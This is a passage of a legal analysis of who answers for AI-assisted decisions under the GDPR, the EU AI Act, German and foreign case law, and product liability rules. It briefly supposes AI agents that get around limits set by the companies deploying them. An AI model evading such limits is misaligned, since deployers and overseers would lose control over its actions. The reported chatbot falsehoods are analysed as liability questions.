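The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the retailer could tell a rejected applicant that the tool would have placed her among the top 50 if it had not treated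 her career break as missing experience.

In this ruling, the CJEU held that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the organisation of its duty to explain them. A retailer that buys an opaque tool must therefore obtain enough information from the vendor to explain the tool's solely automated rejections, or stop using the tool to make them.

An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. The agency may still be able to keep its formula secret from CK, but the authority or court must make that decision.

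Courts and authorities have disagreed about whether the right to an explanation covers decisions in which a human took a real part. The Amsterdam court limited the right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this, arguing that the wording allows a broader reading and that people also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. Austria's data protection authority adopted the broader reading in 2020. The CJEU did not need to settle this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because the dispute concerned automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22.

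### Fines in Italy, Germany and the Netherlands

Data protection authorities have also fined organisations for how they handle automated decisions. Italy's authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million in 2021. Foodinho's system rated its riders and influenced which work they could get. The Garante found that the company had not explained the system properly, had not ensured that its ratings were accurate and fair, and had no procedure for riders to obtain human intervention or contest a decision. Foodinho challenged the fine in court.

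In 2024 the Garante fined the company another €5 million over its handling of more than 35,000 riders' data. It had opened the investigation after a rider died in a road accident during a delivery and the company sent an automatic message closing his account. The Garante again objected to automated decisions about riders, including those that blocked or deactivated accounts. The case also concerned facial recognition and location tracking, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for breaching Article 22.

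In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain automated refusals to customers who asked about them. The company's software had refused several customers' credit card applications even though their credit was good. The case does not establish that automatic refusals are always unlawful. A lender may be able to rely on an exception in Article 22, but it then has to be able to explain the refusal if the customer asks.

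The Dutch data protection authority's fine against Uber is far larger, at nearly €825 million according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case. The Dutch authority found that, between 2018 and 2022, no human had intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replied that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

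In the Amsterdam case, Uber's staff had apparently been involved in some way, and the court had to decide whether their involvement mattered. Here the authority found that nobody had been involved. Its finding on temporary suspensions should also interest deployers that automate only the provisional step, because a driver who cannot work while waiting for a review may lose a week's income even if the review is careful.

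A deployer with a poor review process can already be fined under the GDPR for breaching Article 22. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for breaches of Article 26.

### How the two laws differ

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Under the AI Act, the deployer of a high-risk system must organise oversight whether or not a human takes the final decision.

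| Arrangement | Does Article 22 restrict it? | What will the AI Act require? |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter reads each application, considers facts the tool did not have and can change the result | Probably not | All the deployer's high-risk duties |
| A recruiter approves each rejection within seconds | Probably yes | The same duties, and the employer has probably failed to give her enough support |
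| Rejections go out after 24 hours unless a recruiter blocks them | Yes, at least for those nobody assessed | The same duties, which this arrangement may meet if she can monitor and block rejections effectively |
| A bank's system refuses loans by itself, with each customer's explicit consent | Yes, but the consent exception may permit it | The same duties, including competent overseers |

Suppose the retailer replaces its rushed recruiter with five who have five minutes per application. If they really assess the applicants, the retailer has probably moved its rejections outside Article 22 of the GDPR. From December 2027, if the tool is then subject to the AI Act's high-risk rules, Article 26 of that Act will require good review, and the retailer will still owe all its other duties under that article, such as monitoring the tool and keeping its logs.

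The third row shows that a decision can be solely automated even when oversight is effective. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared recruiter with a veto protects applicants better than one who merely approves each rejection. Even if they are right, the retailer would still need an exception under Article 22 for the rejections that nobody assessed.

Their criticism that Article 22 concerns only whether a human took part applies more to its wording than to its practice, since the guidelines and the Amsterdam judgment both require more than a person's presence. Even so, the test does not measure whether the reviewer's involvement improves the decision. The clinicians in the knee scan study would easily pass it because each could reject the AI's diagnosis, although wrong advice made them less accurate. An employer could likewise satisfy Article 22 with careful recruiters who still absorb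 the tool's bias. Monitoring under the AI Act is more likely to reveal that problem.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

When Metikoš wrote in 2023, the Commission's proposal for the AI Act contained no right to an explanation for the people affected. The final Act includes one in Article 86, which applies when a deployer takes a decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

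Article 86 applies even when a decision is not solely automated, so it covers the applicant whose recruiter carefully considered the tool's ranking. The retailer would have to explain why it rejected her and what the tool contributed to that decision. An honest explanation might reveal that the recruiter had only a minute for each application, and the applicant could then use this to argue that Article 22 of the GDPR applied after all.

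The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, and EU or national law may restrict it. It may also leave a gap when a bank relies on a credit agency's score. Because the Commission's draft guidelines treat the agency as the deployer, the bank could argue that Article 86 does not bind it, while the agency could argue that it took no decision. A court could close this gap by interpreting "decision" as the CJEU did in *SCHUFA*. Meanwhile, a borrower whose score largely determined the outcome can ask the agency for an explanation under the GDPR.

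It is debatable whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The July 2026 amendments postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer could object that no system is high-risk yet, because the amendments postponed Article 6, which gives Annex III systems that status. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly and that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 too.

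The deployer has a better argument under Article 111(2), the transitional rule for older systems. Any system that rejects an applicant before 2 December 2027 is already in service by that date, so the rule protects its deployer unless the design later changes significantly. The applicant therefore probably cannot enforce Article 86 before December 2027, and may not be able to afterwards either if a private employer keeps using the system unchanged. Until a court decides otherwise, a request under Article 15 of the GDPR is the safer course.

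### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a separate bill on data laws. The new text would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. This would change little in practice, because the CJEU already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

The change to the contract exception is more important. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. At present, a customer can argue that an automated loan refusal was unnecessary because a bank employee could have read the application. The proposal would remove that argument, but the bank would still have to offer human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal.

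The EU's amending Regulation of July 2026 did not include this change. It amended the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety and machinery laws, but not the GDPR. The change is in a separate bill, which the European Parliament and the Council must agree to before it can take effect. If the bill became law as proposed, lenders would have less reason to pretend that an employee had made a decision, because they could more easily defend it as an automated one.

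## How courts and regulators have answered the claim that the system did it

In *SCHUFA* and the Uber cases, the organisations said that humans had made the decisions. In other areas of law, organisations have argued that nobody at the organisation should answer for the result because no human was involved. Courts have mostly rejected this argument, although a Berlin court accepted a version of it in June 2026. As of early December 2026, no published ruling appears to apply Article 26 of the AI Act, so a deployer can use these cases only as analogies. Each case's usefulness depends on the law the court applied and on whether the organisation had built the system or only used it.

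### False statements that no employee wrote

The regional court in Kiel ruled on a simple case of automation on 29 February 2024. A business information portal collected official notices and published them in company profiles. Its software linked one notice to the wrong company, so the portal reported that a healthy business would be deleted from the register for lack of assets.

The portal replied that the process was fully automated. The court still held it directly responsible for violating the company's "personality right", which in German civil law protects a business's reputation. The portal had deliberately chosen to publish information through this software, so the fact that no employee had taken part did not excuse it. This was a first-instance ruling about a publication, not about a decision on a person, but a retailer whose ranking tool confused two applicants would be making the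 same argument.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm considered more of these excuses on 12 May 2026, in a case about generative AI. The defendant, Aesthetify, offers beauty treatments. Its two managing directors, who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, are doctors but have no specialist qualification. In April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When the user asked again, it gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. After each answer it offered to book an appointment.

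A consumer association sued under German unfair competition law. Aesthetify blamed the model, arguing that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and that nobody had decided what it would say. It also blamed the outside firm that had built the chatbot and, according to Aesthetify, had trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no such error. It further argued that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

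*A chatbot gone astray*, by the law firm Härting, explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own conduct. The court accepted that nobody could trace a particular answer to a human decision, but Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and had set its limits. The court compared the chatbot with a program that assembles contracts from customers' answers, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the company behind it.

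The court's best evidence that Aesthetify controlled its chatbot was that the company had fixed it. After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off, instructed it to answer neutrally when asked about specialists, and added a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist", all in about two weeks. A retailer that changes its ranking tool's settings after a complaint is right to do so, but will then find it hard to argue that it had no influence over the tool.

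On its own, the repair is weaker evidence than the court suggests, because blocking one known error is much easier than predicting every false answer. The court's alternative reasoning avoids this weakness. Even if the chatbot counted as a third party, Aesthetify should have taken reasonable precautions before launching it, because people considering cosmetic treatment are very likely to ask about a doctor's qualifications, mistakes in health care can be serious, and the fix was easy. The company was also responsible for its contractor's failure to foresee the problem.

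The court also rejected the argument about sceptical customers. It thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and doubted that Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot its customers distrusted. It left open whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

This is the most useful of the German rulings for deployers because Aesthetify had bought its system rather than built it. But the court only ordered the company to stop making the false statements, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition, and to pay €260 for the warning letter. It did not award damages to any patient. According to the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026, and the court had given permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

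### AI answers on social media and in search results

Three other German rulings concern technology companies that publish an AI system's answers themselves. On 23 September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued an injunction against xAI (LG Hamburg, 2025) after its chatbot Grok told a user on the social network X that the campaign organisation Campact received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money.

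The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on Grok's account. The use of AI did not make the statement less factual in readers' eyes, because Grok described its answers as based on facts. The order carries limited weight because the court issued it without a hearing, xAI submitted nothing on whether the claim was true, and the reasoning about AI is only a few sentences long.

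LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, gave much fuller reasons on 28 May 2026. A publishing house and one of its subsidiaries complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary began with "Yes". It then described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do.

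The summary linked the publishers to other companies, though according to the court none of the sources did. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers. They complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text.

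Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. German courts normally hold a search engine responsible for the pages it lists only after someone has alerted it to an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to the summaries, because they weighed and combined sources and made claims found in none of them. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare a summary with the pages behind it. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno's comment on an Oxford law blog, finds the theory of liability unusual, though not the falsehood itself.

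The court also pointed out that Google's argument would leave the victims without a remedy. They could not sue the websites, which had never made the claims, and Google would not have to act unless the violation was obvious. A rejected job applicant would face a similar problem if the retailer could blame the model and the vendor could say it had not rejected anyone.

Google had also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a false statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research, just as a newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. If users had to check every link, the summary would lose much of its purpose. A hiring tool would too if recruiters had to verify every output.

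The Munich court also held that the AI Act did not help the publishers because, so far as it applied at all, it only allowed them to complain to a market surveillance authority and left their other remedies unaffected. The court therefore decided the case under the German Civil Code. Because it described Google as a provider, its finding of control applies more readily to a company that designs its own system than to one that subscribes to someone else's. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the ruling was not final and that Google planned to appeal.

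### A Berlin court accepts the argument

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected an application against a Dublin-based search engine operator. The applicant, part of a perfume group, objected to AI summaries that named cheaper imitations of its scents. It argued that the operator had infringed its trade marks by using them in texts that the operator itself had generated.

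Under the EU Trade Mark Regulation, a company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark itself, in its own commercial communication, and has direct or indirect control over that use. The Berlin court found that the operator did not determine the summaries' content, which depended on which information published by others matched the user's question. The court said the operator only created the technical conditions for showing that information, and a reasonably attentive user would understand that the AI was summarising other people's pages.

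The applicant's claim under unfair competition law failed too, because a perfume seller does not compete with a search engine. The applicant also had not shown that the operator favoured its advertising customers when its AI selected sources.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comment, compares the two rulings. They are partly compatible because they apply different laws to different facts. The Berlin summaries repeated comparisons already on other websites, whereas the Munich summary invented a connection. But the courts disagree about whether the operator controls its AI's answers. The Munich court held that it does, and the Berlin court held that it does not. The Munich view is more convincing, since an operator that can rewrite its algorithms has considerable influence over the answers even if it never chooses an individual one.

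The Berlin ruling would give an ordinary deployer little protection. A retailer that rejects an applicant is sending its own message rather than passing on somebody else's, and it has the final say over whether the rejection goes out. Even a search engine may lose the ruling's protection once it learns of an infringement. The court did not have to decide that question because the perfume company expressly said its case was not about whether the operator had failed to act after learning of one.

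Under the AI Act, a deployer has duties over input data and logs only to the extent that it controls them. Its duties to assign competent overseers and monitor the system do not depend on control, and it can perform them even if it cannot influence the model's output.

### Benefits and shifts

The chatbot rulings concern words that a machine published. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is closer to the uses the AI Act treats as high-risk, because a public authority used software to help choose which families to investigate.

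The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay years of benefits. A self-learning risk model selected some of the applications for manual checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who examined these applications received no information about why the model had given a high score, so they lacked what they needed to review the model.

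The model caused only part of the scandal, and blaming it alone would have excused most of the people who could have stopped it. Officials also acted on suspicions about groups, the authorities read the law as requiring parents to repay everything after small mistakes, and the courts upheld that reading for years. A parliamentary committee criticised the government, parliament and the judiciary in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

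The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. It addressed the fine to the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the tax administration's data processing. The authority objected to three practices: keeping data on the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people, using applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, and using it in the risk model. It found the processing unlawful and discriminatory.

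In April 2022 the authority imposed a further fine of €3.7 million over a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The tax administration had no legal basis for the list, which held more than 270,000 people, many of them without good reason. The authority also criticised poor security, inaccurate records and the tax administration's failure to involve its data protection officer in time.

These fines rest on general data protection principles, not on Article 22 of the GDPR, so the authority did not have to decide whether a human had taken each decision. It asked whether the organisation should have been using the data in this way at all. A benefits office should take these fines more seriously than the chatbot rulings, because if it feeds unlawful data into a fraud-flagging tool, careful review by an official afterwards does not make the data lawful.

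In an employment case, an Italian court addressed the related excuse that the system treated everyone alike because it had no information about their circumstances. The food delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, and higher-ranked riders could choose future shifts first. Riders who cancelled late lost points whether they had overslept, fallen ill or joined a strike.

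On 31 December 2020 the court in Bologna held that this was indirect discrimination and ordered the company to pay €50,000 to the trade unions that had sued. Deliveroo had chosen not to have the system account for riders' reasons for an absence. It had made exceptions for some situations, such as technical faults on the platform, so it could have made others. The court applied Italian non-discrimination law, much of which implements EU directives. This ruling is probably the easiest of those discussed here to apply to an employer whose tool marks applicants down for a career break regardless of the reason.

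### Comparisons from Canada, England and the United States

Courts outside the EU have heard many of the same arguments, though their rulings cannot bind a European deployer or authority. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline did not give such refunds after travel, and it refused to pay him.

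Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that the chatbot was part of that website.

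The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it.

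The airline never explained how its chatbot worked, although commentators sometimes present the case as a ruling on generative AI. The chatbot's answer does resemble the errors described in *Courts to Companies* (2026), a trade-press overview from PYMNTS, where a chatbot fills a gap by inventing something that sounds like company policy. The decision does not bind even other Canadian tribunals, so its influence comes from its clear reasoning. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) starts from the decision when it considers a company's position in South Africa. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) pairs it with the Hamm ruling as a sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

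In June 2025, the English High Court dealt with lawyers' duty to check their citations in two cases heard together. In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, a barrister had cited five invented cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using generative AI, but the court rejected her explanation and concluded that she had either invented the citations deliberately or used AI and lied about it. In the other case, against Qatar National Bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor said he had relied on research his client had done with AI tools.

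The court did not accept this as an excuse. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they would have to check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search. The court referred both lawyers to their professional regulators. It also considered that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them.

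The judges then said that guidance on AI was not enough on its own, and that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical and effective steps to ensure that lawyers follow it. In future cases, the court would ask whether they had done so. This duty is close to the one in Article 26(1), although the English court based it on professional standards and on its own power to supervise lawyers. The comparison is limited because a lawyer can confirm in a minute whether a cited case exists, while a recruiter has no database of correct hiring decisions to check against.

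In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether the vendor can be liable as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

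Workday says that it only supplies the tool and that its customers decide whom to hire, which is the reverse of the deployer's excuse. In July 2024 the court allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If employers had delegated rejecting candidates to its software, as Mobley alleged, Workday could be directly liable under American discrimination law. The judge saw no reason to treat a decision by software differently from one by a person, because doing so would let employers avoid the law by automating.

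In May 2025 the court also preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants over 40 could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. The case is unlikely to help a European employer shift the blame to its vendor, because an agent's liability does not usually release the organisation that gave it the task. If the theory succeeds, the applicant could sue both the employer and the vendor.

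OpenAI, as the model's producer, won a more complete victory in another American case, over ChatGPT output that falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed Walters's defamation claim, partly because users were warned that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist who received the output had not believed it. The court also found no evidence of negligence and no damage.

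The outcome contrasts with the Munich ruling, where Google's argument about sceptical users failed. American defamation law gives speakers more protection, and ChatGPT had given its answer to one person, who quickly found that it was false. The difference in readers matters more to a deployer than the difference in law. A warning may protect a company if the reader can disbelieve the output without consequences, but it does not help an applicant whom an employer rejects because a recruiter believed the score.

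### What financial supervisors expect of management

Financial supervisors have addressed the claim that the system did it before a case reached them. On 30 May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told investment firms in a statement that their management bodies remain responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA also expects those bodies to understand how their firm uses AI. It was explaining existing duties under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, including the duty to act in clients' best interests.

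The statement also covers tools such as ChatGPT that employees use on their own initiative, with or without their managers' knowledge. So a board that has never asked whether its advisers use a chatbot to draft recommendations would gain little by saying it did not know.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) similarly said in an August 2025 opinion that insurers remain responsible for the AI systems they use, whether they developed them or obtained them from someone else. The opinion interprets insurance law for national supervisors and covers only systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as a tool that handles car insurance claims, but not one that sets prices for life insurance.

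Neither document is a ruling or creates a new legal duty, but both matter because the AI Act's monitoring duty relies on financial institutions' existing governance rules. A supervisor that already holds the board responsible for AI-assisted decisions under those rules is unlikely to accept in 2028 that the model alone was at fault.

### Attribution, checking and organisation

The courts and authorities that rejected the excuse did so for different reasons, and the reasons place different demands on a deployer:

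| Reasoning | Where it appears | What the organisation would have to show | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is the organisation's own act | Kiel, Hamm, LG Hamburg, LG München I, *Moffatt* | That it did not run the system or control its use | The definition of a deployer in Article 3 |
| The organisation or professional should have checked | Hamm's alternative reasoning, *Moffatt*, *Ayinde* | That it took reasonable care over the output | Human oversight and monitoring in Article 26(2) and (5) |
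| The organisation arranged its work badly | The Dutch fines, the Deliveroo ruling, the remarks to managers in *Ayinde* | That its data, rules and supervision were adequate | Most of Article 26, especially paragraphs 1, 2, 4 and 5 |

Attribution is the most direct argument for a claimant because it does not depend on how well the organisation prepared. Preparation did not matter in the German cases partly because the claimants asked for injunctions. German courts can order a company to stop a violation without proof of fault, so these rulings do not establish that a careful company would also have to pay damages.

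A wrong output is not in itself a breach of Article 26 of the AI Act, even if it is attributed to the deployer. The Kiel and Munich rulings would therefore help an authority reject the claim that the model is a separate wrongdoer, but would not help it prove that oversight was inadequate.

The duty to check is closer to oversight, but it can put too much responsibility on the last person in the process. It suits lawyers, who choose their own tools and can verify each citation. If it were applied carelessly to a recruiter with 60 seconds per application, it would produce the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. The High Court partly avoided this by asking about managers as well as the lawyers who signed the documents.

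Reasoning based on organisation fits Article 26 best and also deals best with errors that nobody could have predicted individually. The Dutch authority had to show only that the tax administration should not have processed nationality data as it did, not that anyone foresaw what would happen to a particular family.

Courts have not yet tested these principles on AI agents that act for a company with little supervision. CPI's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who must answer to consumers wide open. The Hamm court's reasoning covers part of that question, since Aesthetify's chatbot could already take bookings as well as answer questions, and the court relied on the company's power to set the chatbot's limits.

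That argument weakens if an agent can get around a limit on its own, because a later repair may no longer prove that the company was in control. The court's other argument then strengthens, because a company that launches an agent it knows it cannot reliably restrict has good reason to foresee trouble.

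## Who pays compensation when a high-risk system causes harm

The injunction against Aesthetify stopped its chatbot's false statements but did not compensate anyone who had relied on them. Similarly, from December 2027 an authority will be able to fine the retailer for giving its recruiter 60 seconds per application, but the AI Act gives the rejected applicants no general claim for damages. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, has criticised this gap.

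Injured people therefore have to rely on other laws:

| Route | Who may have to pay | Must the claimant prove fault? | Does it cover purely financial loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The other party, usually the deployer | Depends on national law | Generally yes |
| Discrimination law | The employer or service provider | Not for discrimination in recruitment | Yes |
| Article 82 GDPR | The organisation that processed the data, sometimes its vendor | No, but she must prove a breach | Yes |
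| National fault liability | Anyone whose fault caused the harm | Usually yes | Yes in France, only sometimes in Germany |
| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and sometimes the importer or distributor | No, but she must prove a defect | No |

### Claims against the deployer

A patient at a private clinic has a contract with the clinic, and a borrower whose bank wrongly cancels an existing loan has one with the bank. Contract law can cover purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. German law also presumes that a party that breaks a contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise. Rejected job applicants and first-time borrowers usually have no contract to rely on.

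Discrimination law may help rejected applicants if a hiring tool disadvantaged a protected group. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, such as selection rates of 30% for men and 20% for women, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a German case about sex discrimination in recruitment, the CJEU held that compensation may not depend on the employer's fault, so blaming the model would not help the employer. Member states may cap compensation at three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, but the employer has to prove that the applicant would have been rejected regardless.

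Applicants may struggle to obtain the selection rates. In *Meister* (2012), the CJEU held that EU discrimination law does not entitle a rejected applicant to learn whether the employer hired someone else. But a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one sign of discrimination.

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation from an organisation that breaches data protection law, for example by rejecting a job applicant automatically when no exception in Article 22 applies. The applicant has to prove that the breach harmed her, though the harm need not be serious. The organisation escapes liability only if it proves that it was not responsible, and under the *juris* judgment it cannot do that just by pointing to an employee's mistake. A court can compensate the applicant for distress, but to recover lost wages she has to show that the unlawful procedure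 was why she did not get the job.

### Whether a breach of Article 26 proves negligence

National fault liability is the most general route to compensation. The injured person normally has to prove that somebody acted intentionally or carelessly and that this caused her loss. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that fault-based claims over AI generally depend on these national rules because the EU has not harmonised them.

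Courts often look to statutory duties when they decide how careful an organisation should have been. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, an applicant could argue that a retailer was negligent if it denied its recruiter the necessary support. The retailer could reply that Article 26 concerns only the retailer and the authorities, but it would have trouble explaining why a careful employer would ignore the article. Compliance would help the retailer but not fully protect it, since a court may find that the circumstances required more.

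Causation is often harder to prove than carelessness. In the invented example of 900 rejections, the recruiter restored 15 of the 45 wrongly rejected applicants and missed 30. Suppose that with five minutes per application, she would have restored the same 15 and 21 more. Each of the 30 she missed then has a 70% chance of having lost their place in the process because she rushed. A German court normally requires much greater certainty than that.

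Each applicant must also show that she would have got the job. If restored applicants had a one in ten chance of being hired, the rush deprived her of a 7% chance of getting the job. French courts can award compensation for a lost chance, but German courts generally do not.

Another obstacle in German law is that section 823(1) of the Civil Code, the basic rule on fault liability, protects interests such as life, health and property but not purely financial ones. Section 823(2) can cover purely financial losses by making people liable for breaching a "protective statute", a rule meant to protect individuals, not only the public, from the kind of harm that occurred.

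Whether Article 26 is such a rule is debatable. It may be one because human oversight is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform the individuals concerned. *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023) is a loose precedent. In that case, the CJEU held that EU rules on vehicle approval protect individual buyers as well as the public, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers of cars with unlawful emissions software to claim damages under section 823(2). But the AI Act leaves enforcement to public authorities, and the Commission proposed a separate directive on compensation, which suggests that the Act was not meant to create such claims.

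The argument for a protective statute is strongest for physical injury, which section 823(1) already covers. It is weaker for lost wages or a refused loan, where a protective statute would help claimants most.

### What the new product liability rules cover

A claim against the manufacturer does not depend on fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, even if customers only use it online, and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software.

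Member states have until the same date to adopt the necessary national laws. Austria will probably be late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline the government had not sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria adopts its law, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the Directive itself against a private manufacturer.

The Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work. According to Recital 24, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

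Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient whose condition worsens because a defective diagnostic system missed her tumour can claim her medical costs and lost income from the manufacturer, as well as compensation for pain if national law allows it. A job applicant who loses a year's salary because a ranking tool misread her CV cannot claim that loss under the Directive. If the rejection led to medically certified depression, the Directive would cover that kind of damage, but she would still have to show that the tool was defective. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect or the law requires, so a tool can rank CVs badly without being defective.

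A deployer is not liable under the Directive merely because it used a defective system. It counts as a manufacturer if it develops the system for its own use, presents it under its own name, or substantially modifies it and puts it into service. A hospital that builds its own diagnostic tool could face claims both as the manufacturer and as the patient's care provider.

### Proving that software was defective

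The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

The court must presume that the system was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose this evidence, if an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or if the system breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. One example of such a breach in the recitals is a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. If the patient establishes a defect and the damage is typical of that kind of defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

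A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the defect or the causal link is still excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the patient only has to show that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works or why that makes her case difficult. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

These disclosure rules apply only to defendants, so if the patient sues the manufacturer alone, she cannot use them to obtain the hospital's logs and staffing records. She would have to rely on national procedure or her rights as a patient.

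Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may restrict this defence. They generally cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled. A warning does not make an unsafe product safe, and under the Directive, manufacturers should allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration. The manufacturer of a diagnostic system therefore cannot protect itself just by stating that a doctor must check every result.

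The patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. Her claim normally expires ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for fault-based claims, including claims for losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. It would have made fault easier to prove under existing grounds for liability, without creating new ones. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), an updated version of the proposal, warned that without the directive victims and businesses would face 27 different national regimes.

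A claimant with a plausible case could have asked a court to order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. She could also have requested an order against a provider or deployer she was not suing, if she had first made reasonable attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. If a defendant refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The rejected applicant could have used such an order to obtain the retailer's logs.

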